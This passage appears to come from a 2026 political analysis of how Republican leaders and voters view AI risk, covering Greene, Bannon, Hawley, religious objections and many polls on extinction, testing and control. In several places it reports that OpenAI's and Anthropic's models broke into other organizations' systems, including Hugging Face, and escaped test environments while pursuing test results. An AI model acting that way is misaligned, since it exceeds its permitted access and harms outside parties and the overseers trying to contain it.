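In July she objected again when Trump signed orders to speed up data center construction and discourage state regulation. Baio reported in *MTG again lashes out at Trump this time over his AI plan* that her concerns were federalism and the possible human and environmental effects. In the post, quoted by The Daily Beast, she predicted that counties would compete for data centers that would "steal" water from nearby homes. She also wrote that "Competing with China does not mean become like China" by threatening states' rights and replacing human jobs on a mass scale. She was replying directly to the administration's favorite argument for speed. She warned that the race could make America poorer and less free, not that the winner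 might lose control of the AI it had built.

Greene's break with Trump had other causes. PBS News Hour's *Marjorie Taylor Greene speaks out about President Trump* (2025) traced it to her support for extending health insurance subsidies and for releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Price, Mascaro and Amy reported in *MAGA stalwart Marjorie Taylor Greene, who defied Trump on Epstein files* (2025) that she announced in November 2025 she would resign to avoid a "hurtful and hateful primary". She left Congress in early January. Her departure is poor evidence that Trump punishes Republicans for doubting AI.

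Greene, one of the best-known AI skeptics, left the House before the dispute over loss of control began in earnest. The advertised subjects of her August 2026 interview with PBS, *Marjorie Taylor Greene* (PBS, 2026), were her break with Trump, a possible third party and the treatment of women among Republicans. In her main statements on AI, which date from 2025, she is more a critic of federal policy than a campaigner on catastrophic risk.

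### Bannon: from *War Room* to government approval

Bannon has given AI more airtime than most conservative broadcasters have. In January 2026 he interviewed Mitchell on *War Room* about the four coalitions in her Daily Signal article, as Perrotta (2026) recounts in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*. He called the argument over AI "by far the most vicious and probably most important fight" he had seen in Washington. He thought it had "galvanized everybody" involved but that the public had not noticed it. Mitchell expected that to change once more people saw AI taking their jobs.

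Bannon has focused mainly on jobs, but his program also features Joe Allen, whose book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* has a foreword by Bannon. Allen objects to the goal of superintelligence itself. He told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the industry was trying to copy the human mind and then build something greater, "a de facto God". He considered this among the most blasphemous things anyone could attempt, and thought "even a true dogged atheist should be disturbed".

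Bannon also dislikes the people who build AI. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* describes a rivalry that became public at the end of 2024, when Musk defended visas for skilled foreign workers and Bannon called the program a scam. Bannon later accused Musk of wanting to replace "Homo sapiens 1.0" with a second version. He called Musk, Andreessen and other technology billionaires "completely atheistic, 11-year-old boys," said Americans had handed the country over to them, and said Musk's ideas would lead back to feudalism.

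He took his clearest position on loss of control in October 2025, when he signed a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, also signed.

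Under the first condition, a company would have to show that people could control a superintelligence before building it. Promises to create jobs, protect children and pay for its own electricity would not be enough. Neither Hawley nor Greene had asked for anything so strict. But Bannon was signing a text somebody else wrote, which takes less commitment than the months of broadcasts he had devoted to jobs.

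In May 2026 Bannon joined more than 60 Trump allies in a letter asking the president for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. Humans First, a conservative group that says technology should serve people and not replace them, organized the letter. The signers included the activist Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that promotes safeguards. Axios' *Scoop*, which first reported the letter, noted that even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval of models.

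An agency that only tests models can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but it needs the power of approval to stop the company from releasing it. The signers compared advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation, where the government already has that power. Bannon told Axios that the demand for mandatory testing and approval took the campaign to the "next level".

In one respect, though, the letter's signers asked for less than the October signers, who wanted nobody to build a superintelligence until people knew how to control it. The letter's signers would let companies build any model and submit it for approval afterward. That may be too late, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems during testing, and a check just before release would not have prevented either episode. Such a check might still have kept a model with the same tendencies from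 reaching millions of users.

The letter also dealt more with misuse than with loss of control. Its three examples were models that could help design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. The first involves a person who wants the weapon. The other two could involve either a criminal or a model acting on its own, and the signers did not say which they meant. Testing what a model can do would help with both misuse and loss of control, but finding out whether it would do such things against its makers' wishes takes a different kind of test.

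The signers took care to flatter the president, praising his "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" and blaming "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public. This was sensible because only the administration could grant what they wanted, but it left them dependent on a man who would call the danger a hoax four months later. Their request also fits poorly with the populists' distrust of Washington. A federal official would approve or block each frontier model, and Sacks had warned that such officials would use power over AI to control speech.

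### What do religious conservatives add?

Religious conservatives want many of the same rules as the populists, but for theological reasons. Steinhauser told Woolf that evangelical doubts about AI start from the belief that God created human beings in his own likeness and gave them a rank in creation that nothing else should take. He thought "man's place in the cosmos" was the crux of the issue on the right.

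On this view, people have dignity because God made them, so their worth does not depend on how well they reason or how much they produce, and an employer should not discard them when a machine does better. Hawley told Compact that his faith was "pretty central" to his thinking. He also defended human weakness. He said people marry, make friends and raise children because they need one another, and a technology that promised to remove every frailty would remove that need too.

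Allen and Steinhauser follow the other line of argument, which concerns superintelligence. They argue that a mind above the human mind would usurp a place that belongs to people, or to God. In their view, building it would be wrong in itself, so proof that the machine would always obey would not answer the objection. This could justify an even stricter rule than the October statement, whose signers would accept a superintelligence once it was controllable and had public support. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, objected in fiercer terms at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference, where he called AI developers "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith".

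Many religious leaders are much milder. A group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down, and asked people to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. One of them, Jeff Grenell, told Woolf that he worried about AI replacing critical thought. He tells the pastors he trains that they may use AI to outline a sermon but not to write it.

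Republican critics have also drawn on Catholic teaching. Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a letter on church teaching, shortly before Hawley's gala speech, and Hawley, an evangelical, cited its warning against building a Tower of Babel. In *Josh Hawley, AI, and the Public Good*, John Stonestreet and Timothy Padgett of the Colson Center, an evangelical ministry, concluded from Hawley's essay that AI's destiny should rest in human hands, "not the other way around".

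The Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and family life, has tried to show that this language wins votes. It tested five messages about AI, and *Revolt over AI* (Benson and Atterbury, 2026) reports that those from Hawley and the pope resonated most with Republican voters, while pro-AI statements from Sacks, Altman and Andreessen did worst. Hawley's message was that AI worked "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". The result suggests that moral language about AI appeals to Republicans, but it isn't evidence that they fear losing control of AI.

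Religious belief can also make loss of control seem less likely. Someone who thinks that only God can create a mind may conclude that a machine will never have purposes of its own and so can never rebel. A reasonable reply is that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a test result. Their makers did not want this, and people could see that without settling whether the models had minds or souls.

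### Which of these fears support rules on loss of control?

The most direct reason to support such rules is the fear that an AI system might kill everyone. Anyone with that fear has reason to want outside testing, secure containment and some authority that can halt development. Few leading Republicans had based their case on it before September 2026. When Hawley raised existential risk with Altman, he cited experts' warnings without giving his own judgment.

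The religious objection to a superhuman mind supports a ban on superintelligence but offers little guidance on the less capable models companies already have. A Christian who opposes building "a de facto God" might not object to a model that writes software, even if that model sometimes breaks out of its test environment.

Because they distrust technology billionaires, Hawley and the signers of the May letter concluded that nobody should trust AI companies to check their own products, which is a good argument for outside inspection. But people who distrust the companies may also distrust their warnings. Roger McNamee, an investor turned critic of Silicon Valley, told Woolf that companies began to talk about the probability of doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars and had to make their product look revolutionary. He saw no way for a statistical process applied to stored data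 to threaten humanity's existence, except by causing mass unemployment and then a violent revolution. In September 2026, Vance likewise treated the companies' requests for regulation as a possible trick. A populist who learned from Hawley to suspect everything these companies say could find Vance's argument persuasive.

Concern for sovereignty is just as flexible. Greene used it to defend the states, and Hawley to defend citizens against rule by experts and oligarchs. DeSantis has warned of "a potential existential crisis for self-government", but he was talking about fake videos and manipulation. A state that keeps its authority over AI could require developers to report escapes, or it could do nothing. The argument would fit catastrophic risk better if it held that a people that cannot correct its machines no longer governs itself. The headline of Hawley's June essay came close to saying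 this, but the essay itself did not.

Fears about workers and children give the least support to action on catastrophic risk, because the remedies for them leave frontier models unchanged. Still, these causes have brought senators, parents, unions and churches into a coalition that distrusts the developers' promises, and some members may later support testing models for loss of control.

### Is the alarm really about Silicon Valley?

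Some conservatives think the populists are treating AI as a new form of an old enemy. After Hawley's 2025 speech, a writer in The American Conservative argued that conservatives had struggled since the end of communism to find an ideology to oppose, and that some had now settled on transhumanism. The writer called this "a silly idea" because transhumanism was a fringe notion that conservatives thought was more prominent than it was. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favors rapid technological progress, complained that Hawley had treated the whole AI revolution as mostly a plot by Silicon Valley elites. An administration official told Mitchell that AI was controversial only because of how people were promoting it and where those people came from.

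Bannon's quarrel with Musk began over immigration, and much of Hawley's complaint about AI repeats what he says about smartphones and social media. An AI lobbyist, speaking anonymously, told Benson and Atterbury that critics like Hawley were reaching only "a very insulated group". The lobbyist compared AI to doughnuts, which people buy even though they know they should avoid them, and expected many fears to fade as the tools proved useful.

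But a personal feud does not explain the positions well. Musk responded favorably when Amodei asked for a slower pace, and Bannon had already signed a call to stop work on superintelligence, so the two enemies both favored caution on that question. The motive is also irrelevant once there are facts to check. Bannon may want to restrain AI because he despises the men who build it, but OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed what their models had done. A sounder criticism is that hostility to the builders led populists to focus on transhumanism and billionaires' ambitions and pay too little attention to how the systems behave.

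Another suspicion is that AI safety organizations prompted the populists' warnings. Trump hinted at something similar when he blamed "negative forces" for spreading fear. Safety advocates have sought conservative allies. Steinhauser was running a group that exists to promote safeguards when he signed the May letter, and his colleague Peyton Hornberger told Woolf that the movement has "two big buckets" of concerns, immediate harms and existential threats. When someone posted Hawley's 2025 speech on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose community has long worried about extinction from AI, a commenter recommended building alliances with people like him to slow reckless development.

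The same commenter conceded that Hawley might be less attuned to existential risk than the forum's usual readers. That counts against the theory that safety groups told him what to say. They would presumably have had him spend 2025 warning about systems that escape human control, but he talked about truckers, Gilgamesh and chatbots. Many Republicans also came to the issue independently of those groups. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator and former school counselor, told Woolf that she got involved because Washington was about to undo a state law protecting children. She did not want companies to "beta-test on our kids".

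## How worried are Republican voters about AI catastrophe?

The share of Republicans who express worry about AI ranges from about three in ten to more than eight in ten, depending on how pollsters word the question and how strong an answer they count as worry. Fewer than half of conservatives say they are concerned that AI will end the human race, while more than four in five Republican voters worry that terrorists or hostile governments will exploit it. Both the populist wing and the accelerationists can therefore cite polling that suits their position.

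Pollsters also define the base differently. Some count people who call themselves Republicans, others count conservatives or people who voted for Trump in 2024, and only a few separate out those who identify with MAGA. These groups overlap heavily, but a gap of a few points between two polls may come from the definition alone. Much of the detailed polling also predates the July 2026 disclosures, so respondents had not yet heard that AI models had escaped their tests.

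### How many fear that AI will end humanity?

YouGov, which polls members of its own online panel, has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". On April 3, 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, or 46% in all (YouGov 2023). In a November 2023 poll of 1,989 adults, the total was 43% (YouGov 2023).

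Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, by 45% to 42%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share of liberals who were worried had risen to 61%, while the share of conservatives was 44%.

Conservatives' fear of AI stayed level over three years in which AI advanced from chatbots that wrote school essays to agents that could break into companies. Most conservatives may have settled their view in 2023 and ignored what came afterward. Or events may have alarmed some of them while their party's leaders reassured others, leaving the overall level unchanged.

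Republicans were less worried when YouGov asked about technology in general. Between February 18 and March 1, 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that any technology would end the human race, and 37% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats said yes. At least as many people should have said yes to this broader question, since anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that some technology will. The difference between Republicans and conservatives may explain part of the gap, but the gap also appears among all adults. In 2026, 41% of them worried about any technology, fewer than had worried about AI alone in 2023. Naming AI seems to add a few points, perhaps because it brings a particular story to mind.

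In the same survey, 75% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on moral values, twice the share who were worried about extinction. This was one of the few subjects on which they were more worried than Democrats, and it fits the religious objections that Hawley, Allen and Steinhauser have raised.

A Politico poll of 2,064 adults on September 13–15, 2026, found a higher figure for extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and that 44% of Trump voters would pause AI development. But "at least a moderate risk" is a low threshold. Among all respondents, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% called the risk significant, and 26%, the largest group, called it moderate.

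### What do Republicans think about misuse and testing?

Republican voters are much more united in their concern about the misuse of AI. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 750 of them on May 8–10, 2026, for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which had a margin of error of four points, 83% were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could exploit advanced AI to cause serious harm to Americans, including 43% who were very concerned.

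Most Republican leaders, including Vance, share this fear. The question listed four kinds of bad actor, so respondents who disliked any one of them had enough reason to say yes.

Large majorities also backed government checks. Morning Consult told respondents that Trump was considering a plan to let the federal government test advanced systems for national security risks before their public release, and 77% supported it, while about one in eight opposed it. Given three approaches to oversight, 71% said the law should require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. 81% said the government should have authority to delay a new system's release if national security experts found that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat.

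These answers come close to what Bannon and other Trump allies asked for in their letter the same month. Responses to one question seem to go further. Asked how the government should approach risky AI systems, 50% chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines, another 41% said the government must approve systems as safe before release, and 9% chose neither.

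But two questions earlier, 29% of the same people had preferred voluntary testing or none. So at least 20% of the sample rejected mandatory testing and then chose a form of government review, probably because the later question offered two kinds of government review and no lighter precaution. The 71% from the earlier question is the better measure of how many Republicans want mandatory testing, and it is still a large majority.

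ARI's comparison of statements by two officials is less informative. ARI set Sacks's line that "We've got to let the private sector cook" against Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe", and Bessent's statement won by 71% to 12%. But his promise commits the government to nothing in particular, and an accelerationist could agree with it.

The survey also tested the argument about China in terms flattering to Trump. Morning Consult described him sitting across the table from the Chinese and forcing them to accept American rules that would prevent terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons and ensure that AI never controlled nuclear weapons. Support was 77%. Republicans evidently do not reject the idea of an agreement with Beijing, but any real agreement would need China's consent, and the description left out what China might want in return.

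### Is AI moving too fast, and has government done too little?

Most Republicans think AI is developing too quickly, but the size of the majority varies between polls. In an Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1, 2026, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats held that view (YouGov 2026). Four months later, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, found a far wider gap between the parties, with 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats agreeing (Labow 2026).

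Republicans may have become more relaxed about AI over the summer, but the two polls differ too much in method to establish it. NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, recruits its panel by random selection, while people volunteer for YouGov's. The pollsters also worded the question slightly differently. Together, the polls suggest that somewhere between half and two-thirds of Republicans think AI is moving too fast.

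Some of the others also worry about AI, but not about its speed. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, said AI could make people lazy and leave them with fewer personal connections (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But she said "the speed doesn't really bother me", because she expected any new technology to progress quickly once it got going.

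The best evidence of change in Republican views on regulation comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked mostly the same people the same questions twice in 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI when surveyed between February 17 and March 20, and 58% said so between June 16 and July 19. Democrats went from 77% to 80%. Each wave included just over 500 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of between five and six points, so the Republican rise could be chance.

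In the same surveys, Republican opposition to building new data centers nearby rose from 39% to 54% in four months, about three times the shift in Republican opinion on regulating AI in general. But the accelerationists have few followers on general regulation. Only 9% of Republicans in the summer wave thought government had regulated AI too much, and 31% thought it had done about the right amount.

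Annenberg also asked how AI would affect American life over the next ten years. In the summer, 65% of Republicans expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 57% on children's safety online and 50% on jobs, all harms that people can picture in their own lives. They were less pessimistic about its effect on the country as a whole: 36% expected it to be negative, 22% positive, and most of the rest thought it would come out about even.

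The Institute for Family Studies reached similar conclusions about regulation in January 2026. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people, including a national sample and large samples in Michigan and five Republican states. Nationally, 36% of voters called AI "a big threat" and another 35% called it "concerning". About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and the report found strong support for regulation among Trump voters and conservatives who had not voted.

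The institute had campaigned against preemption before it ran the survey. Toscano and Stone say they worded their questions as neutrally as they could, and point out that several respondents accused them of favoring the AI industry. Those accusations are weak evidence of neutrality, because someone who hates AI may think even a fair question favors the industry. But other pollsters have also found majorities for regulation, so the sponsor's views probably did not produce the result.

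Politico's May 2026 poll, reported in *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda*, separates Trump voters who identify with MAGA from those who do not. Only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI regulation to the market. About three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles that companies would work out for themselves. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

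MAGA and other Trump voters differed when a Politico poll asked them to choose between AI safety and speed. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 54% put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China developed the technology faster as a result. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. MAGA voters were also less likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (42%, compared with 51% of other Trump voters).

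In April, Fox News (2026) found that 57% of MAGA Republicans viewed AI favorably, compared with 53% of Republicans overall. The difference is small, but like Politico's results, it contradicts the common belief that Trump's most devoted supporters are the ones who fear AI. Estes's estimate that "80% plus" of Trump's base sides with the accelerationists' opponents looks much too high for those who call themselves MAGA. Sacks doesn't have a majority of that group either, since fewer than half chose speed.

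### Why do the numbers differ so much?

Much of the variation comes from how strong an answer the pollster counts. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats considered the risks "very serious" in an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21. Most Republicans and Democrats agree that AI carries some risk, but they disagree about how serious it is.

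Here are the main Republican figures, from lowest to highest.

| What people said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | 29% of Republicans | YouGov, September 2026 |
| Concerned that any technology will end the human race | 37% of Republicans | YouGov, February–March 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 44% of conservatives | YouGov, September 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | 54% of Republicans | AP-NORC, from Labow, September 2026 |
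| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 58% of Republicans | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 60% of Trump voters | Politico, from The Express Tribune, September 2026 |
| Support Trump's plan for testing before release | 77% of Republican voters | ARI, May 2026 |
| Concerned that enemies or criminals will exploit AI | 83% of Republican voters | ARI, May 2026 |
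| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 84% of Republicans | University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026 |

People can also be concerned about something without expecting it to happen, as when a parent worries about kidnapping while knowing that it is rare. Someone who tells YouGov that they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is probable, or only that it would be terrible, and the survey answers do not show which.

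Estimates of how many people expect AI to wipe out humanity vary with the time frame in the question. The research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults and estimated that 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In 2023, YouGov asked about the likelihood without giving a time frame, and 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

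Even that last number is less alarming beside the others in the same YouGov survey, in which 70% thought nuclear weapons likely to end humanity, 67% a world war and 62% an act of God. Many people evidently call several ways for the world to end likely, and some of the answers are probably religious beliefs rather than forecasts. A politician who quotes only the AI figure leaves out that many more people thought these older threats likely to end humanity.

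People's answers also change when a question mentions a drawback of safeguards. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation and 18% put innovation first. The question mentioned no drawback to safety. When Politico's question said that putting safety first would let China develop AI faster, support for safety was 54% among non-MAGA Trump voters and 42% among MAGA voters. The polls are four months apart and sampled different groups, so mentioning China does not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains much of it. Competition with China is the administration's main argument for speed, and these results suggest that it persuades the voters closest to Trump.

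Slower AI progress in general seems to bother people less than falling behind a named rival. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 86% of adults would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development. That figure covers every party, though, and Republicans may be less willing to accept a delay.

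An advocacy group can shape a poll's results by choosing which subjects to raise, even if every question is honest. None of ARI's ten questions asked Republicans to weigh testing against the race with China. Several mentioned Trump's plans or remarks, which may have won support from people who care more about backing the president than about AI. ARI wanted to persuade the White House that testing was politically safe, so it made sense to ask how Republicans would feel about a plan Trump backed. But the answers are a poor guide to how they would feel about a plan he opposed.

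### How much does AI matter to them?

Voters can believe that AI may kill everyone without making it a priority when they vote. Between May 29 and June 3, 2026, the magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters of all parties. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

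If 27% of voters expect extinction and 25% expect it without making AI a priority, only about 2% both expect extinction and make AI a priority. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction. It also means that about two-thirds of the voters who put AI near the top of their list don't think extinction is likely, so they must care about AI for other reasons. These fractions are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but fear of extinction was clearly a small part of what made AI a voting issue.

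AI scored much higher in a Fox News poll of March 20–23, 2026, which let people express concern about as many issues as they liked. In it, 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, the same share as for an Iranian nuclear bomb (Fox News, 2026). AI's rank matters more than that total, because voters who are worried about almost everything still have only one vote. AI ranked below inflation (86%), health care (81%), gas prices (80%), unemployment, terrorism and gun violence.

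The Institute for Family Studies studied whether a candidate's position on AI could change votes. Toscano and Stone told each respondent about one Republican or Democratic candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Trump voters favored Republicans who would make companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who supported preemption, but Republican-aligned voters in the individual states the institute studied closely tended to dislike such candidates, most strongly in Michigan and Louisiana.

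Random assignment is a strength because it rules out the possibility that the groups who heard about different positions already differed. But each person heard about only one issue, while in an actual campaign the candidate would also have views on taxes, immigration and abortion, and would face an opponent from the other party. Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking what people say about switching their votes "with a grain of salt". The positions concerned children, state laws and power plants, so the experiment did not test whether a Republican would gain anything by promising to prevent a loss of control over AI.

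AI may not stay a low priority for voters. Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compared it with abortion, saying polls had always shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. A colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way. The magazine's poll offers some evidence that experience with AI affects voters' views. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already in use.

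The Argument and Fox polls both came before the July break-ins and the September warnings from Anthropic's staff, so they may understate how much voters cared by the fall. But nobody died in the break-ins and few voters would have noticed any effect on their own lives, so by Jain's reasoning the danger would have remained theoretical.

### Are they worried about losing control of AI?

Most Republicans want AI kept under human control when pollsters ask about it directly. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure this, and Labow reports that the shares were similar in both parties. This is the best available evidence that the Republican base cares about the issue, because NORC used a random sample, has no stake in the outcome and asked about the US government's priorities rather than a plan of Trump's.

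It is still evidence of a preference, but hardly anyone wants AI to be outside human control. A person, Sacks included, could call control very important while assuming that people will easily keep it.

ARI came closer to describing a loss of control. Morning Consult told its 750 Republicans that Trump had said on Fox News there should be some safeguards "to prevent uncontrolled AI agents from undermining the financial system or the economy". Of these, 89% agreed and 63% agreed strongly, the most intense response to any question in the survey. Trump's name must have helped, and "some safeguards" could mean almost anything. Still, Republicans did not find the idea of an uncontrolled agent too far-fetched to support safeguards against it, even two months before OpenAI's models provided an example.

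The Institute for Family Studies asked about a similar case without mentioning Trump. It described several kinds of harm and asked whether the company responsible should face major fines or penalties. Nationally, 69% of voters said yes for an AI system that went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% said yes for one that gave instructions to a terrorist. Support was generally somewhat higher in the states where the institute had large samples, which were mostly Republican states. Voters were therefore about equally willing to punish companies for loss of control and for misuse. This fits Hawley's proposal to hold companies liable when their agents attack a hospital or a bank, but it is weak evidence about whether people expect such attacks.

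In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Nearly three-quarters of the same respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so many of them must have been thinking mainly of people misusing AI. These figures cover all adults, but Republicans have been less worried than Democrats in every recent poll on extinction that compares them, so it would be surprising if they were more worried about autonomous agents.

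The public is more pessimistic about superintelligence. At the end of September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. That 61% is more than twice the share of voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely. The polls are months apart, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people expect to lose control of a superintelligence but not to die as a result. They may imagine unemployment, manipulation or rule by machines instead.

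The statement Bannon signed in October 2025 would forbid superintelligence until the public strongly supported it, and opposition at that level means the public plainly does not. But Bryson Gillette's results combine all parties, so they can't show that most Republicans agree with Bannon.

The claim that "the base is worried" is therefore only partly true of loss of control. Most Republicans want AI to stay under human control, and most would accept compulsory testing to help keep it there. A large minority is concerned about extinction, but very few voters of any party treat it as a reason to choose a candidate. On this evidence, a Republican senator would be unlikely to face much backlash from voters at home for voting either for or against testing frontier models for signs of escape.

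## Do Republican voters follow Trump on AI?

Far more Republican voters approve of Trump than of his handling of AI, but few disapprove of that handling. In *Trump and AI*, the survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 2026, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job. On his handling of AI policy, 40% approved, 18% disapproved, and 42% were not sure. Trump had called the danger from AI a hoax the day before the survey began.

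If those undecided voters take their views from Trump, Republican support for testing frontier models may last only until he clearly opposes testing, and could grow if he embraces it. If they don't, Republican politicians can disagree with him about AI at less risk to themselves.

### Why would voters take their views from a leader?

Most people have little time for policy and no firm opinion about much of it. Instead of forming their own opinion on an issue, they can rely on an elite cue, which is a party leader's signal to supporters about what to think. The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of these cues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a message influences people only if they receive it and then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages. People tend to reject messages that conflict with their loyalties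 and values, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. They can often recognize it from a politician's name on the message.

The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. If 40% of Republicans heard Trump's claim about a hoax, and it changed the minds of a quarter of them, only 10% of all Republicans would have changed their view. Zaller's model also implies that people with a moderate interest in politics often change their views most, because the least interested hear little and the most interested already have firm opinions.

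Zaller also used this to predict that attentive voters of both parties move toward the same position when their leaders agree, and move apart when their leaders disagree. He found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War, which politicians largely agreed on at first and later divided over.

Voters may also agree with a leader because they chose one who already shared their views. Gabriel Lenz (2012) separated the two explanations in *Follow the Leader?*, using repeated interviews with the same people. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes, and Al Gore opposed it. Lenz found that people who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred. He found little sign that people who already liked the idea moved toward Bush when they learned that he supported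 it, as would be expected if policy decided votes.

Lenz found the same pattern on other issues and in other countries. On this evidence, a Republican who likes Trump and learns that he dismisses AI risk is more likely to change their mind about AI than about Trump. This is also a reason for caution about polls like Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), in which 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Some of those voters would probably forgive a candidate they liked for opposing guardrails, or come to oppose them too. But Lenz also found that voters judge politicians on performance, especially on the economy, so a disaster caused by AI could hurt Trump in a way that his opinions about AI do not.

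Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) tested Trump's own influence in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues over the years, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either one to him. In January 2017 they surveyed about 1,300 people on ten policies, including the minimum wage and immigration. They randomly assigned respondents to read that Trump supported the liberal position, that he supported the conservative one, or nothing about him.

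Republicans became about 15 percentage points more likely to support a liberal policy when they read that Trump supported it. Reading that he took the conservative position made them more conservative, but by less, probably because many already held that position. Learning Trump's position had the most effect on strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and people who called themselves conservatives.

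The researchers assigned the statements at random, so Trump's name must have caused the difference. But everyone in the treatment groups read the cue moments before answering, and no other Republican contradicted it. Barber and Pope measured how readily Republicans accept what Trump says once they hear it. In ordinary life, many never hear it, and others also hear a different message from another Republican.

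### When do cues lose their force?

Voters get less clear guidance from their party when its leaders disagree. Four days after Trump's first posts about a hoax, Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reported that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. The following week, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described other Republicans in Congress who dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as an attempt to make money. A loyal Republican could find support in the party for either view. But Trump is much better known than any of these lawmakers, so their disagreement probably reduced the effect of his message without eliminating it.

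People also rely less on leaders when they know something about the policy. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (John Bullock, 2011) found in experiments on health care policy that the details of a proposal generally affected people's opinions at least as much as learning which party supported it. A Republican who has read how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face has a much better basis for judging the danger without Trump's help than one who knows only that scientists and the president disagree.

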